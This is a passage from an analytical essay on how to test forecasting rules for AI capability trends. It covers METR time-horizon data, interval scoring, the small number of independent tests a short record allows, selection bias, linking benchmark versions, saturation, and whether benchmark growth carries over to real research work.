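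The errors therefore do not support a blanket correction, such as adding half a doubling to every forecast. That would have improved Cotra's January forecast and the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts, but worsened the *AI 2027* forecast for SWE-bench and possibly Cotra's March forecast. The forecasts that were too low mostly stayed close to past levels or an old growth rate after the data had begun to show faster growth. *AI 2027* erred in 2025 by assuming an acceleration that the data did not yet show. If forecasters state the trend, their adjustment in doublings and the reason for it, others can at least find out which of these mistakes the forecasters are making.

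## How should a rule for AI trends be tested, and are the records good enough?

Most comparisons of AI forecasting rules depend on a few outcomes, and analysts have often chosen the rule after seeing those outcomes. In a sound test, analysts choose the rule, the data and the scoring method before the results come in. The test also needs records that measure the same thing throughout, and AI records often fail to do this.

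### A test in six steps

1. Write down the rule, the benchmark version and the models that count, and keep a dated copy of the data.
2. Apply the rule from many past origins, using only figures that were public at each one.
3. Tune the rule on some series and test it on others that played no part in the tuning.
4. Forecast the same outcomes with three simpler methods: no change, a straight line through the logarithms, and a plain average of several extrapolations.
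5. Score the errors in doublings, and count how often the outcomes fall inside the stated intervals.
6. Publish forecasts of outcomes that nobody knows yet.

The dated copy matters because published figures change. In a March post, METR (2026) reported that correcting its curve fitting had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so a forecast could pass on one version of the data and fail on the other. Costa also recommends that forecasters record each model's tools, computing budget and scoring method. Step 2 rules out a less obvious kind of hindsight, such as using the 131-day doubling time since 2023 in a backtest with a 2025 origin, because that estimate dates from January 2026.

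Collopy and Armstrong held out whole series in 1992, and some reanalyses of METR's data similarly hold out tasks. METR fitted its success curves without one family of related tasks, predicted the results on that family, and repeated this for every family. The predictions were best when all models had the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed METR's 228 tasks, also found that a shared slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 scores. These tests show which curve best describes success on unseen tasks, but they do not test any forecast because they do not use release dates.

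The choice of baseline can make a rule look much better than it is. Over three past forecasts of time horizons, averaging the long-run and recent growth rates gave errors of 1.1 doublings, compared with 2.5 for assuming no change and 1.4 for using the long-run rate alone (the log trend). Averaging therefore cut the error by 56% against no change, but by only 21% against the log trend. Almost any upward forecast beats no change on a series that keeps rising, so a rule should be tested against the log trend.

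Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals, takes many forecasts to measure. Even if a forecaster's 90% intervals are exactly right, ten independent forecasts will produce two or more misses about a quarter of the time. Forecasters can also get good coverage from intervals too wide to be useful. A better score adds the interval's width to a penalty for missing it. If the interval should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is:

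width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

A lower interval score is better. Cotra gave a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours for the longest horizon at the end of 2026. The score starts with the width of the range, which is 1.4 doublings. If the outcome falls outside the range, the score adds a penalty of five times the miss in doublings, because α is 0.4. An outcome of 35 hours would therefore score 1.4, and an outcome of 100 hours would score 8.0. A wider range of 5 to 200 hours would score 5.3 for both outcomes.

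A live forecast like Cotra's is the best protection against hindsight, but the forecaster should also say what will count as the outcome if the measure stops working. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) describes METR's benchmark reaching its limit after a reading of about 17 hours, and mentions studies that suggest AI can now do 17 weeks of work or more. Benjamin Todd's estimate for the most powerful models is 30 to 40 hours. At 40 hours a week, 17 weeks is more than four doublings above Todd's estimate, and a forecaster who had not named a source in advance could pick whichever figure fit the forecast better.

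### How many tests does a six-year record allow?

Suppose an analyst has six years of data, needs the first two to estimate a trend, and then makes a forecast every month.

| Lead time | Monthly forecasts with known outcomes | Forecasts that do not overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 43 | 8 |
| 1 year | 37 | 4 |
| 2 years | 25 | 2 |
| 3 years | 13 | 1 |

At a two-year lead, forecasts made a month apart share 23 of the 24 months they cover. One burst of progress can make nearly all 25 forecasts too low, so together they amount to about two independent tests. A rule that is no better than the log trend has a one-in-four chance of beating it in both. Its chance of winning five independent tests in a row would be about 3%, but five tests would require ten years of outcomes, plus the two years for the first fit.

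Shorter lead times allow more tests, but accuracy six months ahead is weak evidence of whether the trend will change in the second year.

Adding series increases the evidence less than proportionally, because the same new models set the records on most benchmarks. If the errors on any two of *n* series have a correlation of *c*, the series provide as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) independent ones. Ten benchmarks with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. Using them over two separate two-year periods therefore gives about three independent tests instead of 20.

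### Choosing after the fact

Analysts tend to notice a benchmark after its scores start rising quickly. Benchmarks on which models make no progress attract less attention and fewer results, so the typical growth rate among well-known benchmarks probably overstates the rate for benchmarks in general. Hypermind's forecasters avoided this problem in 2021 because their four benchmarks were fixed from the start, and the record on one of them barely moved. An analyst running a backtest could list the benchmarks available at each forecast origin and keep any that later stalled.

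The choice of subject has a similar effect. Epoch AI points out that the three measures on which it found an acceleration are weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately targeted these subjects, where a computer can check the answers, and progress may not have sped up in other subjects.

Analysts can also pick the curve after the outcome is known. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable curves fit METR's revised data about equally well, even on data left out of the fitting, but their forecasts differ so widely that one of them will probably seem accurate whatever happens. If each curve independently had a 20% chance of landing close to the outcome by luck, at least one would do so 59% of the time. Analysts therefore have to report every curve they tried, not just the most accurate one.

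### Gaps in the public record

A rule that predicts capability from training compute needs models for which both are known. Costa checked a sample of 62 systems against public records up to August 12, 2026, and found both for only seven.

| | Training compute estimated | No estimate |
|---|---|---|
| METR horizon measured | 7 | 19 |
| No METR horizon | 36 | 0 |

The sample contains 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download. All of them have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a horizon, but most lack a compute estimate. An analyst can draw a line through the seven systems that have both, but better algorithms, more data and different testing methods came with the extra compute, so the line cannot separate their effects. All the missing compute figures belong to closed systems, so treating them as missing at random would also be a mistake.

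Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%, came from METR's time-horizon program. Sixteen sources contributed to the record, but by a standard measure, the results are as concentrated as if 1.85 equally large sources had supplied them. The 52 results are useful, but they do not confirm one another independently, because an error in METR's estimate of a long task's length would affect the results for every model that attempted it.

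That percentage probably overstates the problem for AI measurement in general. Costa chose the systems partly to try to link compute with capability, and describes them as an audit sample rather than a census. Ho and colleagues' capability scale draws on 38 benchmarks. Forecasts of time horizons, however, do depend on METR.

### Linking two versions of a test

When the organization behind a benchmark changes its tasks, models that have taken both versions can connect the old scale to the new one. For time horizons, the link is:

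log₂(new horizon) = *a* + *b* × log₂(old horizon)

If *b* is 1, every horizon changes by the same factor and the growth rate stays the same. If *b* is 1.2, each doubling on the old scale becomes 1.2 doublings on the new one, so growth looks 20% faster even though the models have not changed.

Costa used seven models to estimate *b* for METR's switch to its revised tasks, and got 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out any one model gave values from 1.126 to 1.275. METR's January table also lists both horizons for seven models. An ordinary regression on those figures gives 1.26, but METR later corrected them.

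On the old tasks, horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023. Dividing by 1.206 gives a doubling time of 137 days, close to the 131 days METR measured on the new tasks. Over three years, horizons would grow about 100-fold if they doubled every 165 days and about 260-fold if they doubled every 137 days. The ends of Costa's interval give growth of 110-fold and 600-fold.

Mixing the versions produces a rate that belongs to neither, as METR's January figures for an early GPT-4 and GPT-5 show.

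| Figures used | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks for both | 5.4 minutes | 138 minutes | 6.2 months |
| New tasks for both | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 4.9 months |
| Old for GPT-4, new for GPT-5 | 5.4 minutes | 214 minutes | 5.4 months |

METR's trend line back to 2019 is a mixture of this kind.

Seven models are too few to measure a link precisely. Costa calculates that with seven models, a slope must differ from 1 by about 25% for the difference to have an 80% chance of being detected. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 shared models for METR's tasks and 23 for the link between the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Even a 10% difference matters because, at the old rate, it changes three-year growth by a factor of 1.6. These estimates assume that the noise and the spread of scores stay the same. Deliberately choosing models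 from across the range could reduce the number needed. The regression also treats the old horizons as exact, which usually makes a slope look flatter than it is.

The slope also depends on the scale. Across six models that were tested on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, it was 0.98 in log-odds, 1.31 in percentage points and 1.98 in logarithms. Log-odds suit percentages better than the other two scales, but an analyst should commit to using them before seeing the results.

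In January, METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. Costa suggests repeatedly testing a fixed group of open-weight models, which remain available. This would also add to the seven systems that have both a compute figure and a time horizon. Kinniment and colleagues changed METR's tasks again in November, so comparing a forecast made on the old tasks with a result on the new ones requires testing some models on both.

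### Growth rates are more reliable than levels

METR calculates horizons as if it knew exactly how long each task takes a person. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times, and the horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14%. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3.

A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the corrected doubling time of 129 days it moves the date of any milestone by about five months, however distant the milestone is. But the effect of a wrong doubling time grows with the lead time. Three years of growth is about 360-fold at 129 days, 210-fold if the doubling time is 10% longer, and 690-fold if it is 10% shorter. Even a "robust" growth rate therefore leaves a long-range forecast quite uncertain.

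ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data that would settle this. If it did, the measured times for long tasks are shorter than a typical professional would need. Suppose measured horizons rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, about eight doublings, but the longest tasks would take most professionals twice as long as measured. The true rise would then be nine doublings, and the true doubling time would be 11% shorter than the measured one.

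### Why saturation widens the intervals

METR finds a model's horizon by estimating where its success rate crosses 50%, so it needs tasks that the model often fails. If the slope of the success curve is known, the information an attempt gives about the horizon is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. Once a model solves almost every task, more attempts at the same tasks barely narrow the interval around its horizon.

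Adding harder tasks narrows the interval around a model's estimate. When METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, the upper end was 5.5 times the central estimate.

Because no task is longer than 30 hours, the choice of curve also has more influence on the estimate. METR refitted Claude Opus 4.6's results with a range of reasonable curves, and the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. If the model had solved every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, because its few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and push the 50% point toward longer tasks. Leaving out the public tasks lowered the horizon to about seven hours, mostly because the model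 had done very well on a few machine learning research tasks.

METR is also most likely to have overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Its rough correction for this lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40% but makes little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5. Because the error mainly affects the newest models, it distorts the growth rate as well as their horizons. With a 36% correction, the doubling time between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rises from 4.5 months to 5.0. METR is very unsure of the size of this correction, and considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice of analysis.

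### Does benchmark growth carry over to real work?

A forecast of METR's horizons could be accurate and still give the wrong idea of what AI can do inside a company. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares benchmark-based estimates with data on AI use at OpenAI and Google. Agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the capability index are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, even though Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

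Some of this gap was expected. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the problem, and an expert in that area may be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would account for about two-thirds of the gap at OpenAI, measured in doublings.

A constant gap would do limited damage to a forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every 4.3 months, real work would trail the benchmark by about 22 months. Naam accepts this arithmetic but argues that the gap is widening, which would be more serious. When two versions of a test are linked, a constant gap corresponds to a shift in level, and a widening gap to a slope below 1.

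By METR's curve, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete at a 50% success rate grew about 85% as fast as the benchmark trend from March to October, but at 80% success it grew only about a fifth as fast. The 50% horizon grew by about 1.4 doublings and the 80% horizon by 0.3, compared with 1.6 at the benchmark's pace.

The 80% estimate is also the less reliable of the two. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that its curve has too few parameters to fit the 80% horizon separately, so better results on hard tasks can lower it. The widening gap may partly result from using this kind of curve, though 80% success still matters to anyone who needs dependable results.

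Data on real work also have measurement problems, partly because the overall success rate depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. From August to October, they succeeded on 69% of communication tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). If communication rose from 20% to 50% of the work and infrastructure made up the rest, the overall success rate would rise from 48% to 56% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI also changed its method between its September and November reports.

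Newsroom America reports that the models in METR's November update failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised by the results. Developers have found it harder to use reinforcement learning where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, which is a reason to expect slower progress on such work. But models would also score low on a single date if their judgment were improving as fast as other abilities from a lower start.

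Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the "messiest" half of the tasks, the half most like real work. Many tasks or their solutions were public, so models may have seen them in training. METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its staff's professional networks and had about three successful timings per task. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, but also gave bonuses for speed.

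These objections affect a forecast in different ways. If hourly pay slowed everyone equally, the growth rate would still be right. The worry about public tasks looks minor for most models, since METR found that leaving those tasks out usually changed the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. The 30% figure comes from a study published in March 2025, when the longest horizon was about an hour, so it is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The objection about realism is harder to answer, because AI may improve at a different rate on real tasks.

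METR's defenders point to similar growth on benchmarks in other fields. In a reply on Transformer, Witkin objects that those benchmarks share the flaws of METR's: many use estimated human times, their tasks are just as unrealistic, and developers train hard for all of them. That is a fair reason not to count each benchmark as separate confirmation, but it doesn't show that the growth is an illusion.

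Agents with short horizons at 80% success can still be useful, because a person can check the work and try again. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at list prices, up 62% in a month. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the agents for three months. Heavy use doesn't prove that research is faster, however, and METR says that converting a horizon into a speedup would take much richer data, such as screen recordings or logs from coding tools.

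A forecaster who cares about real work should therefore forecast it as a separate series rather than infer it from the benchmark trend. Nobody can properly test a rule for that series yet, because OpenAI's monthly figures begin in January 2026 and do not contain one complete test at a one-year lead.
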